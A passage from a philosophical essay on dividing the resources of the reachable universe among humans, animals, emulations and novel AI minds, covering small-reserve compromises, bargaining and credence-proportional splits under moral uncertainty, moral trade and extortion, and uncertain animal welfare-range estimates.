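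None of these designs guarantees anything to emulations or novel AI minds. A slice of the pie belongs to a set of values, so emulations get one only if a group with a say in the division wants them to have it. Baum and Owe exclude uploaded humans to focus on cases where optimization clearly means replacement. In the running example, the Earth-Cosmos Binary would protect humans and animals, but emulations would have to compete with novel AI minds for the rest of the cosmos, where a maximizer would give them nothing.

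### The compromise argument

The case for a small reserve has two premises and a conclusion:

1. On a linear view, reserving a small fraction of resources for humans gives up no more than that fraction of the value.
2. On a human-centred view, a small fraction of such enormous wealth is nearly as good as all of it.
3. So a division that reserves a small fraction for humans is nearly the best possible on both views.

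Testing the argument requires a definition of what makes one future 90% as good as another. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025) defines quantities of value by comparing gambles. Extinction has a value of 0, and the best future humanity could realistically achieve has a value of 1. A future is worth 0.9 if it is exactly as good as a 90% chance of the best future and a 10% chance of extinction. By this definition, Shulman and Bostrom's claim about humans is very strong, because someone with an ordinary human perspective would have to prefer 0.01% of the universe for certain to an 89% chance of all of it and an 11% chance of extinction.

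The formula for value forgone supports the first premise as long as no use of resources does more harm than good. Reserves for different kinds add up, so reserving 0.01% for each of 100 kinds could forgo up to 1% of the value, and doing the same for 10,000 kinds would use up all the resources. Harmful uses are a more serious problem. If the worst use of a unit of resources is 10,000 times as bad as the best use is good, humans could cancel out all the value in the other 99.99% by putting their entire 0.01% to the worst use.

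Shulman and Bostrom therefore want any compromise to include measures against the highly efficient production of misery, even if humans lose something as a result. They point out that humanity can thrive without creating superhumanly bad lives, so humans would probably lose little. But humans couldn't do whatever they like in their own galaxies, and somebody would have to enforce the limits.

The claim about the human perspective is more doubtful. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Shulman and Bostrom never explain why having a hundredth of a percent of resources should be 90% as good as having everything. Presumably they assume that extra resources do less and less for people who are already very rich. The post adds that Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* suggested this might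 be wrong, because advanced technology could let humans use very large amounts of resources to become much better off in new ways. Neither paper takes a firm position, so they don't strictly contradict each other.

We can check whether 90% is reasonable by assuming a logarithmic curve, on which every tenfold increase in resources is equally good for humans. Suppose there are 20 billion reachable galaxies (Moorhouse and MacAskill's figure) with 100 billion stars each, all as bright as the Sun. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity now uses, so the total is about 4 × 10^34 times present use, or 34.6 tenfold increases. Going from 0.01% of the total to 100% takes four of those increases. If present use is the zero point, having 0.01% is about 88% as good for humans as having all of it (30.6 ÷ 34.6), which is close to Shulman and Bostrom's guess.

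| Reserve for humans | Fraction of all resources | Galaxies | Value to humans, compared with having everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Solar System | 5 × 10^−22 | less than one | 38% |
| The Milky Way | 5 × 10^−11 | 1 | 70% |
| A quadrillionth for each of 8 billion people | 0.0008% | 160,000 | 85% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 2 million | 88% |
| 10% | 10% | 2 billion | 97% |

Moving the zero point down to a thousandth of present use raises these percentages by at most about five points. The shape of the curve matters much more. If humans want only a wonderful life for everyone now alive, the Solar System is probably plenty. But on the logarithmic curve, the Solar System leaves them with less than half of what they could have had, so a preserve as small as Baum and Owe's smallest might be a considerable sacrifice.

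On some human-centred views, the premise is plainly false. Someone might think that only human lives matter and that each additional good one adds as much value as the last. For them, 0.01% of the universe is worth 0.01% as much as all of it, and every galaxy that goes to digital minds is wasted. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention the possibility that human values are distinctively important and that a future controlled by digital minds would lose almost everything worthwhile. People who believe this would hardly be content with two million galaxies if digital minds governed the other 20 billion. The premise is most plausible for people who mainly want good lives for themselves and those they care about.

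Even if both premises are true, the compromise covers only two views. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, on some environmentalist and suffering-focused views the only good outcome may be to leave most of the accessible cosmos alone as a permanent nature preserve. That isn't possible if 99.99% of it goes to digital minds. A small share also doesn't help when two linear views disagree about which minds to build. Suppose one group wants blissful minds that do nothing but enjoy themselves, and another thinks a life without friendship, knowledge or achievement has almost no value. If each group gets half the galaxies, each achieves only about half of what it wanted.

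### How value grows with resources

How much value a reserve gives up also depends on whether the maximizer's view is linear. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view *fussy* if only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and *easygoing* if many futures would. Linear views are fussy. On such a view, an ideal society that never left the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, and even a civilization spread across all the galaxies would fall far short if it used them in slightly the wrong way. The best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others, so achieving most of the possible value would require devoting most resources to something very close to the best use.

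On a linear view, then, a 0.01% reserve loses only a trivial fraction of the possible value. But with a 10% reserve, hardly anything could go wrong in the rest of the universe before the future fell below the 90% of possible value that Moorhouse and MacAskill require for a near-best future.

Whether reserves sacrifice much less value on a bounded view depends on what the bound applies to. If it applies only to the value humanity creates, the last galaxies may add little, because the total is already near the bound. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, as in MacAskill's Saturation View, we have to include everything that other civilizations have done. The universe is so large, and perhaps infinite, that there are probably a vast number of them, most too far away for us ever to observe. Humanity can then change the total only slightly, and any smooth value function is almost linear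 over a small enough range, so the last galaxies add nearly as much value as the first.

Suppose a million civilizations the size of ours have already produced half the maximum possible value, and total value is x ÷ (x + M), where x is total welfare and M is the amount of welfare that produces half the maximum. The last galaxy humanity uses then adds about a millionth less value than the first. Reserving 10% of the galaxies therefore gives up almost exactly a tenth of the difference humanity can make, just as it would on a linear view.

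Reserves sacrifice almost no value only if the ceiling applies to humanity's own contribution and is low enough to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a *common-sense utopia* of a hundred billion happy and free people, with little suffering among animals or digital minds. Suppose this society, around a single star, gets us halfway to the ceiling. On the same kind of curve, a thousand such societies would achieve 99.9% of the possible value. Twenty billion galaxies have room for far more than a thousand, so we could set aside 10% or even 90% of them and lose almost nothing. The division between kinds would hardly matter, since humans alone could nearly reach the ceiling. If the ceiling is so high that even 20 billion galaxies would barely approach it, the view is again close to linear, and a 10% reserve loses nearly 10% of the value we could otherwise achieve.

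Even when the ceiling is low, the result depends on how the view treats suffering. The view could subtract all the bads from all the goods and then apply the curve to what is left. A little suffering inside the reserve would then have almost no effect, because there is so much happiness to offset it. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to apply one curve to the goods and another to the bads before combining the results. But then, if one happy star system gets halfway to the ceiling for goods, one equally miserable star system gets halfway to the limit for bads. That reduces the value of the whole future to less than half of the maximum, however well everything else goes.

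On a view that counts goods and bads separately, a reserve therefore sacrifices either almost no value or an enormous amount, depending on what happens inside it. In a Milky Way preserve with 100 billion stars, the misery could not exceed one star system's worth in 100 billion. A 0.01% reserve has about 2 × 10^17 stars, so the permitted proportion would be two million times smaller. The optimized galaxies would have to be just as free of misery, but it may be easier to rule out suffering in a single checked design than among free humans and wild animals. Someone with this view might want close supervision of the reserve even though they don't need its resources. They would have even more reason to want it if there is no limit to how bad suffering can get, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is more plausible.

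Counting goods and bads together avoids this but has odd results of its own. If a future contained a million galaxies of happiness and a million of misery that exactly cancelled out, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn it from no better than extinction into mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill also object to any ceiling on humanity's contribution alone, because it can lead us to choose a gamble that is worse for the universe as a whole. They conclude that easygoing views are a narrow and fairly implausible group.

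If they are right, a maximizer should expect to lose roughly the reserved fraction. Their conclusion also counts against the claim that a human-centred view is satisfied with very little, since a moral view satisfied so easily would have to be easygoing. The conclusion is less of a problem if the claim is about what people want for themselves, because someone can be content with a small share of the universe without thinking the universe is nearly as good as it could be.

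### The fraction and the absolute loss

Häggström objects that the loss shouldn't be measured as a fraction. Someone choosing between hedonium everywhere and hedonium everywhere except the Milky Way can affect only the Milky Way, so the other galaxies are irrelevant. He supposes that the preserve would hold 10^24 thriving beings and that the same galaxy could instead hold 10^45 even happier beings. Choosing the preserve would then be far worse than anything anyone has done on Earth. He suggests that defending it by pointing to the other galaxies may be as misguided as excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive.

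Of the reserves larger than the Solar System, one galaxy is also the smallest loss for the maximizer. A 0.01% reserve takes two million galaxies, and a 10% reserve takes two billion. At 10^45 beings per galaxy, the maximizer loses 2 × 10^51 happy lives in the first case and 2 × 10^54 in the second.

Häggström is right that the other galaxies are irrelevant on a linear view, because each galaxy adds the same value whatever happens elsewhere. But they matter on a bounded view with a low ceiling, because once they have brought the total close to the ceiling, one more galaxy adds almost nothing. The bounded view doesn't commit anyone to excusing murder, which wrongs a particular person however much value there is elsewhere. By contrast, the 10^45 happier beings would never exist if humans kept the Milky Way, and it is at least disputed whether that wrongs or harms them.

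Bostrom can also accept the size of the loss and still defend his claim about giving great weight to morality. Suppose a billionaire gives away 9.999 billion dollars and keeps one million. If it costs 5,000 dollars to save a life, the million could have saved 200 people, and a strict utilitarian will say that keeping it is wrong. Yet few of us would say that this person gave little weight to charity. Häggström judges the chooser by how much good the preserve prevents, while the fraction measures how much humans are willing to give up of what they might have kept. The fraction seems a better measure of how much someone cares about morality, although giving up a large one doesn't make the choice right.

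Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, and admits that in such extreme circumstances he might accept the argument from fractions that he has just criticized.

The fraction is most useful for deciding when to make a deal. Suppose that maximizers and defenders of humanity will fight over the universe unless they agree to divide it, and that the winner takes everything. Maximizers with a linear view do better by accepting a 0.01% reserve for humans unless their chance of winning is above 99.99%. The reserve would take two million galaxies from them, a huge loss in absolute terms, but refusing it would put 20 billion at risk. On the logarithmic curve, the defenders do better by accepting the reserve unless their own chance of winning is above about 88%. If the two sides agree even roughly about who would win, there will almost always be a deal that both prefer, and the damage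 from a fight would make it more attractive still.

This reason for a reserve no longer applies if one side is already certain to win. Häggström imagines such a case, in which Bostrom finishes the AI's program alone, with nobody to bargain with. A maximizer in that position would need some other reason to set aside a galaxy, such as doubt about their own moral theory.

If the winner is uncertain, the size of the reserve largely determines whether a maximizer should accept it. A 10% reserve is worth accepting only if the maximizer's chance of winning without a deal is below 90%, assuming the deal would last. A maximizer who is 95% sure of winning should therefore accept a 0.01% reserve but refuse a 10% one.

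## Setting shares by confidence in each moral view

A maximizer with no rivals to bargain with may still doubt their own moral theory, and a civilization could use such doubts to set the size of each share. Under this proposal, each moral view controls resources in proportion to the credence placed in it. Suppose a civilization has 50% credence in a human-first view, which puts everything into human lives, 20% in an animal-first view, and 30% in a digital-first view, which puts everything into the digital minds with the highest expected value per unit. In the running example, humans then get 50 of the 100 units, animals 20 and novel AI minds 30.

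Each kind of mind gets its share through the moral views that favour it. The human share therefore depends on how confident the civilization is that humans should come first, even if everyone agrees that humans are moral patients. By a maximizer's standard, the split has an expected value of only 3,086 out of a possible 10,000. But a civilization with 50% credence in the human-first view has no reason to treat that standard as the only one.

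### Splitting in proportion to credence

Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, imagines an investment banker who plans to donate most of what she earns. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours protecting future generations from climate change. Giving 60% of the money to health and 40% to climate seems sensible, yet the usual theories of moral uncertainty don't recommend it. If she acts on the theory she finds most credible, everything goes to health. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness normally leads to the same result. Suppose each theory rates a dollar to its favourite cause five times as highly as a dollar to the other, and h% of the money goes to health. Expected choiceworthiness is then

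0.6 × (100 + 4h) + 0.4 × (500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h

which is highest when h is 100.

Some large donors already split their money in roughly this way. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, cites Open Philanthropy, which makes grants for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars. Under its policy of *worldview diversification*, Open Philanthropy divides its credence among several worldviews and allocates some money to each. The match with Lloyd's proposal is loose because each worldview combines moral and factual positions, and because Kaczmarek and colleagues find the stated rationale somewhat imprecise.

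The appeal of splitting could also come from a bias. Lloyd mentions that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four fifths into stocks. He replies that his intuition about the banker survives reflection far better than any intuition about splitting savings. That won't persuade anyone who doesn't share his intuition about the banker, so the proposal needs a rationale.

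### Moral views as property owners

Lloyd's rationale is an analogy with a market. People with conflicting desires and limited resources can settle who gets what by owning property and trading it. Lloyd suggests that a morally uncertain person is in a similar position, with different parts of herself pulling her in different directions.

In his *property rights theory*, each moral theory that the decision-maker gives some credence has an imaginary agent who is certain that the theory is true and wants exactly what it recommends. Each agent starts with a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the credence in its theory. It can spend this share in any way open to the decision-maker, and it can make contracts with the other agents. Once the agents have made all the deals they want, the decision-maker should carry out their combined choices. The banker's two agents have no reason to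 trade, so each donates its own share, and the money is split 60 to 40.

Contracts matter because splitting resources without them can leave every theory worse off. In another case, two theories have equal credence and there are 100 units to spend on three goods. Each unit spent on the first, second or third good is worth 10, 9 or −10 respectively under the first theory, and −10, 9 or 10 under the second. If each theory's agent spends its half on its favourite good, the result is worth 0 under both theories. Agreeing to spend all 100 units on the second good would instead yield 900 under both.

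When several deals are possible, Lloyd first discards any that leaves an agent worse off than no deal, or that could be better for one agent without being worse for another. For each agent, he then scores each remaining deal by the fraction of remaining deals that the agent doesn't prefer to it. He picks the deal whose lowest score is highest. In the case of the three goods, buying only the middle one scores 50% with both agents, and any other deal scores less with one of them. Lloyd prefers rankings because some moral theories treat risk in ways that standard utility theory can't represent.

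Agents can also trade influence now for influence later. Suppose 100 units are available now and another 100 later. Under the first agent's theory, the most valuable use is available only now, and under the second agent's, only later. In Lloyd's figures, the result is worth 750 under each theory if the agents split both batches equally, and 1,100 if the first agent controls all of the first batch and the second agent all of the second. A human-first agent might similarly take more of the resources near Earth in the next few thousand years and leave distant galaxies to the others.

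Lloyd doesn't hold anyone to deals that rest on outdated beliefs. In one example, a second batch of 100 units has a 20% chance of arriving, and one agent dreads what the other would do with it. That agent gives up all influence over the first batch in return for control of about 75 units of the second. If the second batch arrives, Lloyd recalculates the deal as if both agents had known it would, and the agent gets only about 55. He treats changes in moral credence the same way. If a civilization's credence in the human-first view fell from 50% to 5%, the human share of whatever it had not yet divided would also fall.

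### Bargaining from the proportional split

Kaczmarek and colleagues keep Lloyd's initial shares but choose among deals differently. Their *Moral Marketplace Theory* develops a proposal from Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, and uses the *Nash bargaining solution*, named after the mathematician John Nash. With two theories, the best deal is the one that maximizes

(value of the deal − value of the fallback, on theory 1) × (value of the deal − value of the fallback, on theory 2)

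If the representatives of the theories can't agree, the fallback here is the proportional split. Multiplying the gains favours deals that benefit both sides about equally. For example, gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while gains of 2 and 6 have a product of 12.

Suppose a donor has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours creating more happy people, and in anti-natalism, which holds that creating anyone is a grave wrong. A fertility charity would add two children and a contraception charity would prevent two births. If she splits her money between them, she achieves nothing on either theory. Bed nets against malaria are fairly good on both theories, so representatives of the two theories agree to spend everything on nets.

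Some choices can't be split. In another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mine shaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking one shaft saves every animal in it but none in the other, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. The rescuer has equal credence in Peter Singer's view that all these animals have the same moral status and in a version of Shelly Kagan's view on which a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe. On Singer's view, blocking the giraffes' shaft scores 10, blocking the canaries' scores 20 and blocking neither scores 18. On Kagan's, the scores are 10, 5 and 9. If the representatives of the two views toss a coin for who decides, the expected score is 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither scores higher on both, so the representatives agree to it.

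If no deal is available, a lottery weighted by credence decides, and people disagree about whether that is acceptable. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90% in one that forbids it. The lottery has a one-in-ten chance of ending in a killing that she is 90% sure is gravely wrong. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to let the representatives bargain as if there will be a lottery, and then choose the option most likely to win it.

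Toby Newberry and Toby Ord described a similar arrangement in a 2021 report on the *moral parliament*, an imaginary parliament in which delegates represent moral theories and decide what to do. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) traces the idea to Nick Bostrom and others. Under ordinary majority rule, the delegates for one view could take every galaxy if they held 51% of the seats. Newberry and Ord suggest *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. This gives even a large majority a reason to make deals with the minority.

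### Weighting the product by credence

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use credence in another way. Their representatives own nothing at the start, and credence determines how much weight each one's gain has. The best option maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ

where uᵢ is the option's value on theory i, dᵢ is the value of the fallback and pᵢ is the credence. Splitting a theory into two identical copies with half the credence each doesn't change the result, because the two exponents add up to the original one. The unweighted product that Kaczmarek and colleagues use lacks this protection, since a second copy of a representative would count its gain twice.

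We can apply the formula to the three views about humans, animals and digital minds. Let xᵢ be the share that goes to view i's favoured kind, and suppose each view's value is linear, so that uᵢ = kᵢ × xᵢ, where kᵢ measures how much the view says is at stake. Let the fallback be zero for every view. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing its logarithm:

0.5 ln x₁ + 0.2 ln x₂ + 0.3 ln x₃ + a constant that contains the k's

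At the maximum, moving a small amount of resources from one kind of mind to another must make no difference, so 0.5/x₁, 0.2/x₂ and 0.3/x₃ are all equal. Since the shares add up to 1, they are 50%, 20% and 30%. Multiplying the stakes under the digital-first view by a million would change only the constant, not the shares.

The result is very different if a view is easy to satisfy. Suppose that 0.01% of resources fully satisfies the human-first view. Giving humans more would add nothing to the human-first term and reduce the other two, so humans get exactly 0.01%, while animals and novel AI minds get about 40% and 60%. The human share is almost the same as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, even though the civilization has 50% credence that humans should come first.

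The choice of fallback can matter as much as the credences. The table gives the human share for three fallbacks and three versions of the human-first view. In the logarithmic version, each tenfold increase in energy use above humanity's present level is equally good, as in the earlier calculations for reserves. The other two moral views remain linear.

| Fallback | Human-first view linear | Logarithmic | Satisfied by 0.01% |
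|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every view | 50% | 1.3% | 0.01% |
| A lottery for all the resources, with odds equal to the credences | 50% | 1.4% | 0.01% |
| The proportional split | 50% | 50% | 0.01% to 50% |

Under the proportional split, a human-first representative who even slightly wants more than half of the resources will never agree to less. One who needs only 0.01% would neither gain from any deal nor lose by giving the rest away. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a man is torn between buying his dream car and donating the money to save a child. Common-sense morality allows either choice, while Singer's utilitarianism requires the donation. They conclude that the common-sense representative may use its part of the money either way. The same reasoning would permit a civilization to set aside nearly ten billion galaxies for a view that has no use for them.

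Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that there is any fact about what would happen if one person's moral theories failed to agree, and they propose choosing whichever fallback gives sensible results. Lloyd objects that the lottery penalizes caution. If the theory favouring global health has 60% credence but values money by its square root, its representative will accept as little as 36% of the money to avoid the risk of losing the lottery, and ends up with half. He sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share. In the division of galaxies, though, the same feature frees resources from a view that hardly benefits from them, which will seem an advantage to anyone who cares about waste.

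In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the bargaining approach inferior to maximizing expected choiceworthiness. In the published version of their paper, they say it is an open question whether the bargaining approach is better or worse than one form of that theory.

### Insensitivity to stakes

Bargaining ignores how much is at stake according to each view, and its supporters regard this as one of its main advantages. A maximizer gives everything to the fifth kind of mind discussed earlier, which has a one-in-a-million chance of moral status and a value of a billion per unit. If a civilization has one-in-a-million credence in a view that puts this kind first, the proportional split gives the kind a millionth of the resources, or 20,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. That is generous for such an improbable view, but it leaves almost everything to the others. Inventing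 more such views can't raise their combined share above the total credence they deserve.

Yet sometimes the stakes seem relevant. Suppose someone becomes convinced that one of two equally credible theories is a hundred times as serious about everything as they had thought. Under Lloyd's theory this changes nothing, since the credences are still 50% each. Lloyd answers that one can't compare stakes across moral theories, and cites total and average utilitarianism as evidence. Suppose a unit of total happiness matters as much on the total view as a unit of average happiness does on the average view. Then raising the population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness makes 12 billion times as much difference on the total view, which is absurd. Choosing another exchange rate causes the reverse problem in other cases.

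Lloyd's answer is less convincing when two theories differ only in which beings count. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord compare a utilitarianism that includes animals with one that excludes them. Both measure human welfare in the same way, so saving a human life seems to matter equally on both. Lloyd replies that the inclusive theory might assign less value to humans, because it sometimes puts animals' interests ahead of theirs. But parents who must sometimes put a second child first don't therefore care less about their first. If the two theories share a scale, more is at stake on the inclusive theory whenever a decision affects both humans and animals, and a proportional split doesn't account for this.

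Bargaining does respond to how much different choices matter within a single view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a woman with equal credence in two moral theories who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to helping homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. The donation matters more under one theory, and the killing matters more under the other. If she considers both decisions together, she follows each theory on the decision that matters more under it, so she lets two die and funds the work on extinction. If she takes the decisions separately, she can't make this trade. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the *problem of small worlds* and think any choice of how much to consider at once is arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest including every plan that she can actually decide on now. A civilization that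 can plan for billions of galaxies would therefore bargain over all of them together, since it would miss many of the gains from trade if it decided about each galaxy separately.

### Factual doubt and moral doubt

A share set by credence depends heavily on whether a civilization's doubt is moral or factual. In Lloyd's model, the agents disagree about morality but share the decision-maker's beliefs about most facts. If the civilization is certain that only total welfare matters, and unsure only whether novel AI minds and the other kinds are conscious, then a single agent owns all 100 units. It gives them all to novel AI minds, as a maximizer would.

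Suppose instead that the civilization knows all the facts about these minds, and that the probabilities in the running example express moral doubt about which kinds count. If the doubts are independent, there is a 10% credence that novel AI minds count, and the agents for those views spend everything on them. A further 54% of credence is in views on which emulations count and novel AI minds don't. Views on which animals count and no digital minds do have 32.4%, and views on which only humans count have 3.6%. The division is therefore as follows:

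| | Humans | Animals | Emulations | Novel AI minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about facts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Doubt about morality | 3.6 | 32.4 | 54 | 10 |

The probabilities are the same in both rows, but the guarantee depends on whether the doubt is classed as factual or moral. That makes it fragile, because the two kinds of doubt will be hard to separate in practice. Whether a certain program has desires may be a factual question, whether desires without consciousness are enough for moral status is a moral one, and theories of consciousness are disputed on both philosophical and scientific grounds.

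### Kinds that no view puts first

Suppose we have 50% credence in the human-first view, 20% in the animal-first view and 30% in the digital-first view. Emulations get nothing, because each representative spends its share on what its view ranks first, and no view ranks emulations first. This is true even if emulations matter a great deal on all three views.

Bargaining can still direct resources to such a kind. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with two theories and three options. Each theory's best option scores 1 on that theory and 0 on the other, while the third option scores 0.7 on both. Suppose the theories are a human-first view and a digital-first view with equal credence, and the third option is emulations. Emulations might be nearly as good as biological humans on the first view, because they think and love as humans do, and nearly as good as novel AI minds on the second,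 because they need few resources to run. If the representatives divide the resources equally between humans and AI minds, the result scores 0.5 on each view. If they put everything into emulations, it scores 0.7 on each.

So the representatives agree to fill the universe with emulations, and biological humans and novel AI minds get nothing. The proportional split guarantees something to every view, but a view's representative may trade away the kind of mind that view favours for something that ranks almost as high on it. Anyone who thinks humans themselves are owed a share, however well a human-first view is satisfied, needs a separate rule that the representatives can't bargain away.

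### Trade and threats between groups

The same logic applies to real groups with different values, but their power also affects the bargain. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce suffering in the wild even if most habitats disappear. They are racing to build an AI that will settle the dispute, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the expected value of racing is 50 for each. But the welfarists could agree to remove only the 60% of suffering wild animals that the ecologists care about least, mostly insects, and to keep some of every species. Both sides might value that compromise at about 60.

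Tomasik thinks the terms of such a compromise depend on each side's chance of winning a fight. Those chances needn't match how confident anyone should be in each side's values, and neither animals nor future minds have any power of their own. He also points out that some groups would rather fight. If a group thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much to them as all of it, so they would prefer a 50% chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half.

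Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines how far *moral trade*, Toby Ord's term for exchange between people with different moral views, could improve the future. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia that fits in the Milky Way, and a minority of total utilitarians want as many galaxies as possible. If the majority owns four fifths of every galaxy and the utilitarians own one fifth, neither group gets quite what it wants. The utilitarians could trade their share of the Milky Way for the majority's share of the other galaxies, which would bring both groups close to their ideal. Other deals are possible because groups value different resources and locations, discount the future at different rates or feel differently about risk. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make trades easier to find and contracts much easier to enforce.

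Two groups can also gain if a single use of resources serves both. People who value only pleasure and people who value wisdom could build a society whose members are blissful and wise. Both groups would prefer this to the equal split between blissful minds and accomplished ones, which gave each only half of what it wanted. But Forethought doubts that people with linear views will often find such hybrids, since the best use of a galaxy on one view is probably very specific and nearly worthless on the other. People with similar views may even gain less from trade than people with dissimilar ones. For example, two groups who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have little to offer each other.

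Forethought recommends giving easily satisfied views at least the small share they need, but adds that timing matters, because people who could be content with a modest share while fairly poor may value each further galaxy as much as the last once they are very rich. No small share will satisfy them then.

Threats can destroy these gains. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, and she threatens to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, the world is worse by his standards than if Alice had never existed. Even if carrying out such threats uses only a small fraction of all resources, the harm can cancel out the good done with the rest. A small reserve held by humans could do the same if they put it to its worst use.

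Guaranteeing a share to each kind of mind does not protect against extortion. A group that controls a fifth of all resources on behalf of animals is an obvious target, because anyone with a spare galaxy can breed miserable animals there and demand payment to stop. Forethought thinks it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires large sacrifices. Banning cruelty in every group's territory would remove this leverage, but Forethought isn't sure that all the groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevents threats, or that the system would be stable if they did.

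## Whether doubt about moral weights supports a guarantee

Almost every division considered so far depends on how much welfare a unit of resources yields in each kind of mind, and nobody has measured that for any digital mind. If the estimates are likely to be badly wrong, a guaranteed share for every kind looks like sensible insurance. A maximizer will answer that we should improve the estimates and, in the meantime, act on the average of what seems possible. Estimates for animals give some idea of how wrong the estimates for digital minds could be, because researchers have at least tried to compare animals with humans.

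### How far the estimates for animals diverge

An individual's *welfare range* is the difference between the best and the worst welfare it can have at a given time. Rethink Priorities estimated the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species, assuming *hedonism*, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect welfare. Since nobody can measure directly how intense a carp's pain is, the researchers searched the scientific literature for more than 100 traits that might be connected with intensity, such as parental care or the ability to unlearn a rewarded response. They fed the results into several models and adjusted for how fast each species may experience time and how likely it is to be sentient. Seven of the species show the spread, with humans at 1:

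| Species | Median | Range from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

Rethink Priorities' high estimate of a chicken's moral weight is more than 400 times its low one, and its estimates for shrimp range from zero to more than a human's weight. It calls these figures placeholders, though the best available. Assuming hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, it has 65% credence that the weights of humans and the farmed vertebrates are within a factor of ten of one another. Bees ranked above salmon, which the researchers find implausible, but they saw no non-arbitrary way to correct it.

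The latest revision of the project is a 2024 book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, whose website calls the results tentative and a proof of concept. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer reports that the basic method hasn't changed. He stands by the modest claim that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than ours.

Other methods give very different answers. *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* takes an animal's neurons as a fraction of a human's and raises that fraction to a power between 0 and 2. An animal with a millionth of our neurons, which is roughly what a shrimp has, then has a welfare range of 1 at a power of 0, a millionth at a power of 1 and a trillionth at a power of 2. A power of 0.188, which fits the book's estimates fairly well, gives about 0.07. Višak (2022) argues on philosophical grounds that members of different species have the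 same capacity for welfare however clever they are, which matches a power of 0. The choice between theories of welfare seems to matter less. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* concludes that giving up hedonism would probably change the estimated differences by less than a factor of ten, since pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most theories.

Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, objects that the main model counts traits as either present or absent. Shrimp and bonobos are both "social", but a bonobo's social life is far more complex. A list of 5,000 traits instead of 48 might also produce quite different results, because sophisticated animals would have many more of the narrow ones. Fischer agrees with these criticisms in his reply. He calls the models toys that nobody should trust on their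 own, and says that their errors run in both directions, because more research on fish and flies would probably raise the estimates for those animals, while grading traits by degree would lower some estimates. But he thinks the alternatives deserve just as little confidence, and he assumes no difference between species unless someone can justify one.

Assuming similarity to humans is a reasonable default for animals because human abilities evolved, and many animals have precursors or variants of them. A novel AI mind has no such ancestry, so it isn't clear that either similarity or difference should be the starting point.

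More data may help less than we would hope. *Welfare comparisons within and across species* describes the problem as underdetermination. If two animals differ on some indicator of welfare, one may be feeling better, or the same feeling may produce different readings in each. We can tell which explanation is right only by assuming that the animals are similar in some respect. That is a small assumption for a mouse and a rat, but making it for a human and a data centre would settle in advance most of what we wanted to find out.

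### The choice of unit

A maximizer can accept all this and still take an average over the possibilities. But the average can depend on which kind of mind one measures the others against. Suppose a unit of resources spent on AI minds is worth either 0.1 or 10 times as much as a unit spent on humans, and the two hypotheses are equally likely. We can set the value of a unit spent on humans at 1 under both hypotheses, or we can do the same for AI minds:

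| | If AI minds are worth 0.1 of humans | If AI minds are worth 10 times humans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, in human units | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI minds, in human units | 0.1 | 10 | 5.05 |
| Humans, in AI units | 10 | 0.1 | 5.05 |
| AI minds, in AI units | 1 | 1 | 1 |

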